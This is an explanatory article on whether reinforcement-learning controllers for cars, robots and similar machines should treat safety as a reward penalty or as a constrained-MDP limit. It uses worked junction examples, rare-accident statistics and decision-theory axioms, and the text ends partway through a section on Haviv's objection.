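# Safety as a constraint or as a reward term in safety-critical control

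## What it means to make safety a reward term or a constraint

Safety-critical control is the automatic control of machines that can injure people or destroy property if they are controlled badly, such as cars, aircraft, surgical robots and power plants. Before a computer can search for good behaviour, the designer has to express mathematically both the controller's task, such as carrying a passenger across town, and the harms it should avoid. There are two standard ways to do this. Making safety a reward term means scoring the task and the harms on a single scale and looking for the behaviour with the highest total. Making safety a constraint means scoring only the task and ruling out any behaviour that causes more than a stated amount of harm.

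The choice matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to get the highest score it can. Nobody writes the behaviour by hand, so if the designer leaves a harm out of the score or gives it the wrong weight, nothing later in training corrects the mistake.

### A car at a junction

*Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (Dong and Guo, 2025) simulates a car approaching a four-way junction without traffic lights, and the simulation has all the parts of the standard model. The learned controller takes over 30 metres before the stop line. At each moment it receives the *state*, which consists of the car's distance from the line, its speed, the waiting times and queues for eight movements through the junction, and a map of which patches of the junction other vehicles occupy. It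 then picks an *action*, here an acceleration between −3 and +3 metres per second squared. The car and the other vehicles then move, which produces a new state. That state depends partly on chance, because nobody can be certain whether another vehicle will wait.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. It can be as simple as "accelerate if the gap is longer than four seconds, otherwise brake" or as complex as a trained neural network.

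After each action, the learner receives a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trip, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps from now is then multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Traffic is partly random, so the same policy produces different returns on different trips, and the learner maximises the expected return, the average over all the ways the trip could go. The states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

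### One score, or a score and a limit

Now separate what the passenger wants from what everyone wants to avoid. Let the task reward measure progress through the junction, and let a separate number, the *cost*, record the harm at each step: 1 if the car hits something, 0 if it doesn't. Write π for a policy, R(π) for its expected task return and C(π) for its expected total cost. The *weighted-sum objective* is then:

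maximise over π: R(π) − w × C(π)

The number w is the *penalty weight*, which the designer fixes before training. It sets how many points of task reward offset one unit of cost. At w = 1,000, one extra collision increases the total reward whenever it brings in more than 1,000 points of progress. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that this form is convenient because subtracting w times the cost from the reward at every step gives an ordinary MDP, which any standard learning algorithm can work on. A designer who wants to penalize several harms adds several terms. Dong and Guo's reward has three terms, for efficiency, predicted collision risk and immediate conflict, each with its own coefficient.

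The constrained objective keeps the two quantities apart:

maximise over π: R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here d is the *limit*, the largest expected cost the designer will accept, measured in the cost's own units, such as collisions per trip, hard brakes per hour or litres of fuel. An MDP with one or more such costs and limits is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. A policy that stays within every limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest task return, if any policy is feasible. The formula gives no credit for staying further below a limit than necessary.

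*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form at a junction in the driving simulator CARLA, where a cyclist runs a red light while one vehicle follows a metre behind the car and another drives alongside. A collision with any of the three counts for 50 points, and each has its own limit of 0.1 points per trip. Because a trip ends at the first collision, this limit allows a collision with the cyclist in at most one trip in 500, ignoring discounting. Three further limits cap a running measure of risk, which combines how soon a collision looks likely with how violent it would be. The task reward also deducts 100 points for a collision, the same amount it gives for reaching the destination. Real systems often mix constraints and reward terms like this, so the sharp distinction between them is partly a simplification.

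OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a 2019 release of practice tasks for constrained learning, illustrates the contrast with a car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine.

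An example with made-up numbers shows what each designer learns, and when. Four policies are available at the junction, and each policy's score is its task return per crossing minus w times its collisions per crossing.

| Policy | Task return per crossing | Collisions per 10,000 crossings | Score at w = 500 | Score at w = 1,000 | Score at w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 9 | 20 | 8.0 | 7.0 | −11.0 |
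| Ordinary | 8 | 4 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Patient | 6 | 1 | 5.95 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a designer sets w at 500, the pushy policy scores highest, and the designer learns only after training that it causes 20 collisions in 10,000 crossings. At 1,000 the ordinary policy scores highest, and at 10,000 the patient one does. Above 60,000, the highest-scoring car never leaves the stop line. Something similar can happen in practice. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a paper on reward design for driving, warns that giving progress the lowest weight risks a car that learns to stay where it is.

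A designer who instead sets the limit at 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings gets the ordinary policy without choosing a weight, but learns only afterward how many points the limit sacrifices. Compared with pushy driving, the ordinary policy earns 10,000 fewer points over 10,000 crossings and avoids 16 collisions, a loss of 625 points for each collision avoided. Tightening the limit to 1 would lose another 20,000 points and avoid three more collisions, or nearly 6,700 points for each. The designer may find that trade well worth making or absurd.

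A designer who fixes the weight on harm therefore doesn't know how much harm will result until after training, while one who fixes a limit doesn't know how much reward must be given up to meet it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same point about deep learning in general in *Position*, where they describe the level of harm under a fixed coefficient as a by-product of that coefficient. With a limit, the acceptable level is part of the problem statement, and training has to find the trade-off, commonly by adjusting a penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, until the limit holds.

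### What the limit applies to

How strict a safety constraint is depends on what the designer limits. Wachi, Shen and Sui describe seven versions in use in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For driving, these differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average, a probability or every moment.

An *expected-cost constraint*, such as C(π) ≤ d, limits the average total cost. In driving, it could be "no more than two hard brakes per trip, on average". The standard CMDP uses this kind of constraint, which is also the most popular in research. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the fact that expected cost adds up over time exactly as the return does, so the same methods can handle both.

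A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a bad event happens at all during a trip. For example, it might allow the car to pass within a metre of a pedestrian in at most one trip in 1,000. A trip with fifty close passes counts once, though it would add fifty to an expected total. Any trip with a bad event contains at least one, so the probability of a bad event can never exceed the expected number per trip. Holding the expected number of close passes to 0.001 per trip therefore also holds the chance of any close pass to 0.001. But holding the chance to 0.001 doesn't hold the expected number to 0.001, because if one trip in 1,000 contains fifty close passes and the rest contain none, the expected number is 0.05. Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so some researchers constrain the expected number instead, which is a more cautious limit.

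A *per-step constraint* must hold at every step of every trip. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a minimum distance to other vehicles. Wachi and colleagues add the case where the permitted value changes during the trip, as a speed limit does from one road to the next. Learning under a per-step constraint is difficult, and engineers often enforce it with a separate safety filter that replaces a forbidden action before the car carries it out.

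Only the per-step form of the constraint forbids every violation, and only for the quantity in the formula. A constraint on the average still permits harm. In the table above, a fleet that makes a million crossings under the ordinary policy can expect 400 collisions while satisfying the constraint. The harm can also be concentrated in a few trips. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that has no cost in 90 trips out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the limit of 25, but one trip in ten has a cost four times that limit.

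They found the same pattern in trained controllers. On a simulated task in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards, again with a limit of 25, a widely used algorithm called constrained policy optimisation averaged a cost of 19 per run. In the worst tenth of runs the average was 139. The robot had also become bad at its job, with a return of 2.9 where three other algorithms got about 25, so the low average cost had not come cheap either. (Those three broke the limit even on average.)

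*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with high probability, that the learning process selects only policies whose average cost is within the limit. Any single trip can still exceed that limit. To apply a stricter limit while the machine is running, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a threshold for each action, which depends on how much of the cost budget and how much time remain.

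Making a safety limit a constraint doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it. The best policy in Lian and colleagues' experiments collided in 9% of test runs, although their three collision limits together allow about 0.6%.

### Where the two formulations come from

The constrained form comes from operations research, the mathematics of running systems such as warehouses, factories and networks. From 1960 researchers began to solve MDPs by linear programming, a method for maximising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of MDPs with additional constraints to the chapter on "state-action frequencies" in Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook. This approach solves for how often the controller should be in each state and take each action, rather than directly for which action to take in each state. Return and cost are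 then both sums of each frequency times its reward or its cost, so a limit on the cost is just one more linear inequality in the program.

The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), treats a controller that minimises one objective subject to inequality constraints on others. Its publisher, Routledge, lists delays, loss probabilities and throughput as objectives, and one chapter deals with a single-server queue. The limits in this tradition were therefore on quality of service, and the same mathematics can be used to constrain injuries, comfort or fuel use. The best policy may have to randomise, which looks odd on a road. If the limit in the table were 5 collisions instead of 4, the optimum would be to drive the pushy way at random at 1 crossing in 16 and the ordinary way at the rest, which would use up the allowance exactly.

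The weighted sum has no comparable founding text. It grew out of reward design in reinforcement learning, where the learner has a single reward and researchers subtract from it to discourage unwanted behavior. It is still the usual practice in automated driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the typical reward as a weighted linear combination of attributes such as safety, efficiency and comfort, and Lian and colleagues say the predominant approach to safety is to include large penalties in the reward.

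Researchers defend three positions on how to handle safety. Advocates of constraints hold that a harm nobody is entitled to trade for performance should have its own limit, which the controller must respect while it maximises the task reward. Advocates of a reward term argue, as *ROSARL* (2023) does, that a second signal and a new learning objective are unnecessary if the designer finds a better reward function. Advocates of a priority ordering would rank the objectives instead of setting a single limit or an exchange rate between them. A lower-ranked objective, such as comfort, would then count only in choosing among options that are equally good on every higher-ranked one.

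## The case for making safety a constraint

Advocates of constraints first object that progress and harm have different units. A car's progress is measured in metres, minutes or completed trips, and its harm in collisions or injuries. A penalty weight converts collisions into points so that the two can be added, but the sum has no meaning of its own, since the same score can describe a fast car that sometimes crashes or a slow one that almost never does. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the weight also means nothing in isolation. It only sets how much one term counts relative to the others, so its effect depends on the scale of the other terms.

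With the collision weight at 1,000, the ordinary policy scores highest of the four made-up policies at the junction, with 7.6 points against 7.0 for the pushy one. If an engineer doubles the task reward, perhaps to speed up training, and leaves the weight alone, the pushy policy scores 18 − 2 = 16 and the ordinary one 16 − 0.4 = 15.6. Training now leads to the pushy policy, and collisions rise from 4 to 20 in 10,000 crossings. Under a limit of 4 collisions per 10,000 crossings, doubling the reward changes nothing, because the ordinary policy is still the best of those within the limit.

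Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the weight on the cost, and the weight can matter a lot. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for learners that work from images, includes one that subtracts the weighted cost from the reward. Its designers tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 and found the learner "highly sensitive" to the choice. With a weight of 1, though, which the designers had picked arbitrarily, the same learner earned the most reward of any method within the cost threshold on two of the tasks.

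A penalty can fail for reasons other than bad scaling. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a collision penalty of 100 points may not deter a learner whose estimate of future reward is wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### What separate limits make possible

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) applies the argument to lane changes on motorways. Its constraints don't depend on the scale of the reward, and each can cover its own period, as in "fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds". To express that rule with discounted penalties, a designer would have to choose a discount factor that covers 10 seconds and penalties whose sum over that time corresponds to exactly two lane changes.

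Kalweit and colleagues say that separating the return from the constraints also makes the learned behaviour easier to interpret. If the car stays behind a slow lorry, an engineer can check whether a rule blocked the lane change or the expected gain was too small. A weighted reward combines both factors into one total, so the engineer can't tell from it which was the reason.

They don't extend this advantage to every constrained method. Reward constrained policy optimisation adds the cost to the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that it adjusts during training. In their view, this leaves no clear distinction between return and violation. Their own method removes forbidden actions from the car's choices. Their claim about interpretability therefore supports rules that act directly on the choice of action more than it supports the multiplier methods that researchers commonly use to solve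 CMDPs.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper that introduced Safety Gym, conjectures that safety constraints can be reused across tasks. Robots that assemble different products need different task rewards, but a rule against striking people applies to all of them, so engineers should be able to carry its cost function from one job to the next. The paper also notes that a fixed weight on a safety penalty, even one that produces a safe final policy, does not limit harm during training, which matters if a machine learns in the real world.

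Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured quantity doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A constraint's limit can mark that point, but a weighted sum has no standard way to do so. The argument fits clearance from a parked car, where a third metre adds little, but it fits collisions less well, because each one avoided is a gain, down to zero.

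Some critics reply that constraints only move the problem to the cost function, which somebody still has to write. If it is badly written, a controller can be unsafe while meeting every limit. Ray and colleagues answer that engineers can train a cost function on human judgments, just as they do with reward functions. That removes the need to write every cost by hand, but a learned cost can be wrong too.

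### Keeping the signals apart during training

Several projects in 2026 also kept reward and safety cost separate within the training algorithm. Many learners contain a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. If the designer has already mixed the cost into the reward, the critic learns to predict the mixture. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that changing the penalty weight then invalidates what the critic has learned. Its method uses separate critics for reward and cost, and combines their estimates only when updating the policy.

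A less obvious coupling arises in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training language and vision models. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt is scored by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the engineer adds the reward and the costs together before this scoring, they all share one standard deviation, so changing the multiplier on one cost changes the influence of the reward and every other cost.

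For example, suppose the task reward, a collision cost and a discomfort cost vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a multiplier of 1. Their combined standard deviation is √3, about 1.7, and dividing by this gives each a weight of 0.58 in the update. Raising the collision multiplier to 3 increases the combined standard deviation to √11, about 3.3. The collision weight rises to 0.90, only about 1.6 times its previous value, and the task and discomfort weights fall to 0.30 each. Standardising each signal separately before combining them fixes this.

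*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this remedy to train robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Learning by trial and error on a real arm could break things, so *SafeDojo* runs the trials inside a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each proposed movement.

For each instruction, the model proposes a group of 16 movement sequences. An image classifier scores every imagined frame for success at the task, and the average score is the task reward. A separate network, the safety head, estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, and the average over the 16 riskiest steps is the cost. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the group's average cost is above the budget of 0.2 and falls when it is below. For example, if the average cost is 0.3, the multiplier rises by 0.05 × (0.3 − 0.2)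 = 0.005.

SafeDojo scores progress and safety separately because they don't always go together. An arm can reach the right cup but knock over a bottle on the way, or it can touch nothing and never reach the cup. A single hand-made score can be the same for both failures, even though they need opposite corrections.

The design loses some of the clarity that advocates of constraints promise. It sets a budget of 0.2 on the average predicted contact probability at the 16 riskiest steps, which isn't a collision rate and would be hard for a safety inspector to interpret. The budget also limits predicted contact, not actual contact, so if the safety head misses a glass shelf, the policy can stay within budget and still hit the shelf.

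SafeDojo keeps the reward and cost scores separate only until just before it updates the policy, when it subtracts the multiplied cost score from the reward score. One set of network weights therefore still has to serve both aims. *FAITH* (2026) makes the more general point that safety and performance compete within policy training, whether a method uses fixed penalties, uses adjustable multipliers, or alternates between improving reward and reducing violations. An update that makes the car safer can undo some of its progress at the task.

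### Accidents too rare to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object to the weighted sum on statistical grounds. They consider a car learning to overtake. A trip without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly. A trip with an accident earns −r. If the probability of an accident is p, accidents contribute only −p × r to the expected return.

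If p is one in a billion and the penalty is 1,000 points, the expected loss is a millionth of a point. If a completed overtake scores 1 and an abandoned one scores −1, a reckless policy can make up that loss by completing one extra overtake in two million. For accidents to count as much as overtaking, r must be on the order of 1/p, or a billion points here. The three researchers want r to be much larger than that.

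But a penalty that size gives the return a very high variance (the average squared distance from the mean), which grows roughly as p × r². With an accident probability p of one in a billion and a penalty r of a billion, the variance is about 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁹. The standard deviation is then more than 30,000 points, for a score that otherwise stays between −1 and 1. A smaller penalty would reduce the variance, but then accidents would hardly affect the expected return.

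This makes learning very difficult because the learner never observes the expected return and has to estimate it from sample trips. The typical error of an average over n trips is the standard deviation divided by √n, so getting the error down to a tenth of a point would take a hundred billion trips. A batch of a million trips has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an accident. In the other 999 of every 1,000 batches, recklessness appears to carry no penalty, and training pushes the policy towards it. When a batch does contain an accident, its average falls by 1,000 points, which hides anything the learner could have learned about overtaking from the other trips.

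Researchers usually reduce this kind of noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from each trip's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't help here, because the learner would have to estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns. No calculation can change the average wait for the first accident, which is about 1/p trips.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, later generalized the argument. They assume that only a small share of the data, the critical events, contains information about safety. Under a further simplifying assumption, if that share is one in a million, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of an estimate from the critical events alone. One of their three proposed remedies is to train on those events. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the learner also needs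 near misses, which show how a car avoided a crash.

Limiting the expected number of collisions doesn't avoid the problem. If the limit is one collision in a billion trips, checking whether a policy meets it means estimating a rate that low. An estimate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 collisions, or a hundred billion trips. This is the same number as with the penalty, because multiplying each collision by a billion changes the units without adding information. A Lagrange multiplier large enough to enforce the limit would also have to be of the order of a billion, which would recreate the original penalty.

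Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) make this difficulty explicit in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They prove that a car with accident probability p has at least a 13% chance of completing 1/p test drives without an accident, so those drives can't reliably distinguish it from a car that never crashes. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and suggest that the public would want machines to be 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating that at 30 miles an hour would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning software would mean repeating all of that driving.

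One response is to learn about the worst events from milder ones. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises limits on expected cost for overlooking rare disasters, and instead uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses it, because very few observations come from the far end of the distribution. The estimate is good only if moderately bad trips resemble disastrous ones, but the 2017 paper suggests that the link between "almost an accident" and an accident probably fails in exactly the difficult, rare cases.

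Simulation has eased the shortage since 2016. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulators fast enough to train driving policies on far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. In one of them, Gigaflow, researchers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. A learner can collect plenty of crashes from that much driving. But the 2017 paper's objection to simulators still applies. A new policy may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers don't react as real ones would, the resulting crashes never appear in the simulator, even if it predicted the previous policy's accident rate perfectly.

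### Rules outside the learner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learning system. In their 2016 design, a learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle or go ahead of it. A separate planner, which involves no learning, considers paths over the next second and rejects any that leave the road or come too close to another vehicle's predicted position. It then picks the remaining path that best matches the Desires, still using a weighted sum to balance speed, lane position and the choices about other vehicles.

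The 2017 paper gives such rules a precise form, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is:

v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of half a second, and illustrative values of 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b_min and b_max, the gap is about 43 metres. If the gap gets any shorter, the rear car has to brake once the response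 time is over.

A car that follows this rule provably never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof relies on assumptions about other drivers rather than on accident data, and assuming worse behaviour from them makes the car drive more cautiously. If b_max is infinite, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the required gap grows to 68 metres. The paper therefore proposes that regulators set these values. Statistics are still needed to assess the sensors, because the rule can't prevent a crash if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

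The rare-accident argument is thus a strong case for per-step rules about what the car may do, but a much weaker one for the standard CMDP, which limits an average. A CMDP can avoid part of the problem by limiting something more common than collisions, such as following too closely, but its safety then depends on how well that quantity predicts crashes.

### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues would object to a fixed penalty even if learning from samples were easy, because the penalty changes what the developer has committed to. In the October 2026 version of *Position*, they argue that a fixed penalty turns a requirement into something the training process can trade for performance. For example, a developer might require a language model never to give unsafe responses, but a fixed penalty might produce one that gives a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without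 anyone having to write that trade down.

Supporters of constraints argue that using a reward weight weakens accountability. In the junction example, reducing the safety weight from 10,000 to 1,000 raises collisions from 1 to 4 in 10,000 crossings, but the change looks like routine tuning in the project's records. With a constraint, a developer would have to raise the stated limit from 1 collision to 4 to get the same behavior, and a manager or regulator could see that and object. Outsiders can also test whether the car meets a stated limit.

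This argument depends on the developer stating a safety level. A developer who trained with a weighted reward would be just as accountable as one who used a constraint if they published a maximum collision rate and refused to release any car that exceeded it. But a constraint requires the developer to state a level, while a penalty weight makes that step easy to skip.

Ramirez and colleagues limit their case to non-negotiable requirements. They also exempt penalties on only the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, which are a classical way to solve constrained problems. Their other two objections to fixed weights are that sometimes no weight gives the constrained solution and that finding a good weight can take many training runs.

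The first counterargument they discuss is that a penalty may describe the problem better. If a quantity is a preference, is one aim among several, or has no clear threshold, a hard limit is more precise than the problem justifies. They agree, and advise developers to decide whether something is a requirement or a preference before choosing a method. A legal minimum distance from cyclists is clearly a requirement, but a smooth ride is harder to classify because there is no particular amount of jolting at which a ride becomes unacceptable.

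Two more counterarguments, both practical, are that fixed penalties fit into ordinary training software and that they often work well enough after moderate tuning. Ramirez and colleagues reply to the first that the Lagrangian approach keeps most of the same software and added only about 5% to the training time in one test and 2% in another. They reply to the second that an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as meeting a requirement.

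The last two counterarguments that Ramirez and colleagues consider are harder to dismiss. Constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, and a policy that meets a limit on its training data may break it in use. They reply that noisy data affects penalties too, and that requirements enforced through penalties may not carry over to new situations any better. This reply defends constraints in a comparison with fixed penalty weights, but it doesn't show that the limit will hold, and the limit did not hold at the CARLA junction.

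## The case for keeping safety in the reward

The case for putting safety in the reward rests on a general claim about goals. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers now call the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If he is right, the reward can express safety goals too.

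Many people find it hard to believe that a single reward can express every goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the example of an autonomous taxi between an airport and a university that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, which seems like a lot to express in one number. They worked out exactly which goals a reward can express, rather than defending or attacking the hypothesis.

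### The five axioms

They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is everything the car observes and does on a trip. Traffic is partly random, so the designer has to compare lotteries over histories, such as a 99% chance of a smooth trip with a 1% chance of a collision. Four of their axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who built the theory of expected utility on them in the 1940s:

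- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

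A designer whose preferences satisfy continuity must be willing to trade some safety for other things. If the designer prefers a punctual trip to a late one, and a late trip to a crash, there must be some nonzero probability of crashing, perhaps one in a billion, that the designer would accept to avoid being late.

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, covers cases where the same event happens before either of two possible futures. The event may weaken the designer's preference between those futures, by a discount factor that depends on the event, but may not reverse that preference. A rule such as "no more than two hard brakes per trip" breaks this axiom, because whether another hard brake is acceptable depends on how many there have been. The designer can usually fix this by adding the number of hard brakes so far to the state.

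Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a discount factor γ exist such that lotteries with a higher expected value are always the preferred ones, where the value u of an event t followed by a history h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount factor can differ from one event to another. Without the fifth axiom, a suitable reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, so a machine with limited memory may not be able to compute it.

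The theorem establishes that some reward exists, not that the right one is progress minus a fixed multiple of collisions. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from the designer's preferences, but the designer must already have those preferences, including what risk of a crash is worth taking to arrive on time.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that rewards have often been chosen more for how well they suit standard algorithms than for what they can express. Some of the largest driving simulations, such as Gigaflow, have trained their drivers with a single reward.

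### A constraint that reverses a preference

A constrained objective can break the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues show this with a machine that chooses between L and R twice. Each of the four possible histories has a task reward and a second reward, which can stand for a safety score.

| History | Task reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
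| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected task reward while keeping the expected safety score at or above zero. The machine chooses between option A, an equal chance of RL and RR, and option B, LL for certain. Now suppose a coin is flipped after it chooses, and the machine gets its chosen option on heads but RR on tails.

| Lottery | Expected task reward | Expected safety score | Within the limit? |
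|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| A on heads, RR on tails | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B on heads, RR on tails | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Without the coin, A is better because B breaks the limit. With the coin, both options are within the limit, and B is better because it earns more. Yet tails leads to RR either way, so it gives no reason to change the choice on heads. The preference reverses because the surplus safety on tails now offsets the harm that B does on heads. A fleet operator could use the same reasoning to justify aggressive driving in towns by citing the uneventful motorway trips that its cars make anyway.

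A fixed weight can't produce this reversal. If each point of safety score is worth w points of task reward, A beats B when 0.5 > 1 − w, or w > 0.5. With the coin, A beats B when 0.25 + 0.5w > 0.5, which is again w > 0.5.

### Rejecting the axioms

One objection is that nobody has to accept the axioms, least of all for safety. Abel, a co-author of the 2023 paper, argues with Ho and Harutyunyan in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a designer who writes down a reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They are open to other ways of stating goals, including constraints.

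Abel and colleagues question completeness because some values may not be comparable. Their example is happiness and justice, and another might be a minute of a passenger's time and a pedestrian's injury. They also question independence, citing a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. But if the 89% chance of one million is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. This combination of choices violates independence. People who choose this way seem to value certainty for its own sake, and a safety engineer might too.

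A regulator has an even simpler answer to the coin example, which is that it makes sense to count motorway and town trips together if the public cares about the total number of injuries a fleet causes.

One well-known drawback of rejecting the independence axiom is that free information can make a controller do worse. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found a chance-constrained problem in which perfect and partial information both had negative value, and perfect information was the worse of the two.

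Ice on the road can produce the same pattern. Suppose a car earns 10 points for each night it drives fast and 4 for each night it drives slowly. One night in ten is icy, and a fast car always skids on ice. The designer allows a 10% chance of skidding. Without an ice sensor, the car can drive fast every night and just meet the limit, so it averages 10 points.

Now the designer fits a perfect sensor and applies the same limit each night, given the sensor's reading. On icy nights a fast car would certainly skid, so it must drive slowly, and its average falls to 9.4. With a cheaper sensor that detects ice on half the icy nights and never gives a false alarm, the average is 9.7. When this sensor gives no warning, the chance of ice is about 5%, so the car can still drive fast. The cheaper sensor therefore lowers the task return by 0.3 points a night, and the perfect one lowers it by 0.6.

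The sensors do make the car safer, cutting skids from 10% of nights to 5% with the cheap sensor and to none with the perfect one, but the constrained objective gives no credit for that. The designer could avoid the loss by applying the limit to all nights together, so that the car can ignore the sensor and earn 10 points as before. But then it would drive fast on nights when it knows the road is icy. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau also used a numerical example to show how hard it is to make sense of the value of information under chance constraints. With a single reward the problem doesn't arise, because a controller that maximises expected reward can always ignore free information and do no worse than before.

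### Actions that depend on how the trip might have started

In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every starting state, so the designer doesn't need to know how often the system starts in each one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) uses a two-state machine to show that there may be no such policy under a constraint.

In the left state, the machine can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of task reward and a safety score of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns 1 point of task reward and a safety score of +1. Only the first step counts, and the expected safety score must be at least zero.

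Let b be the probability of starting on the left, and p the probability that the machine stays there. The expected safety score is (1 − b) − b × (1 − p). The best policy moves right as often as the limit allows, so when b is above one half, the best p is:

p = (2b − 1) / b

At b = 0.75, 25 of every 100 runs start on the right and earn 25 points of safety. The other 75 start on the left, and the machine can use those points to move right in 25 of them. It stays on the left in the remaining 50, so p is 2/3. At b = 1 there are no points to use, so the machine always stays and p is 1. If b is one half or less, it always moves.

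So the right action in the left state depends on how likely the machine was to start there, even though its current state is known. A car trained under such a limit could learn to push through a busy junction because most of its other junctions were empty. In a busier city, the same policy would break the limit.

The best policy here also has to randomise, like the mixture of pushy and ordinary driving at the junction. Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to explain afterwards, but requiring a policy that never randomises makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in reasonable time when there are many states.

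### Haviv's objection

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, had already raised a related objection by finding a constrained problem whose only optimal policy violates *Bellman's principle of optimality*. The principle holds that the best policy for a whole problem is also the best policy from any state it leads to. Planning algorithms rely on this when they work backwards from the end of a task.

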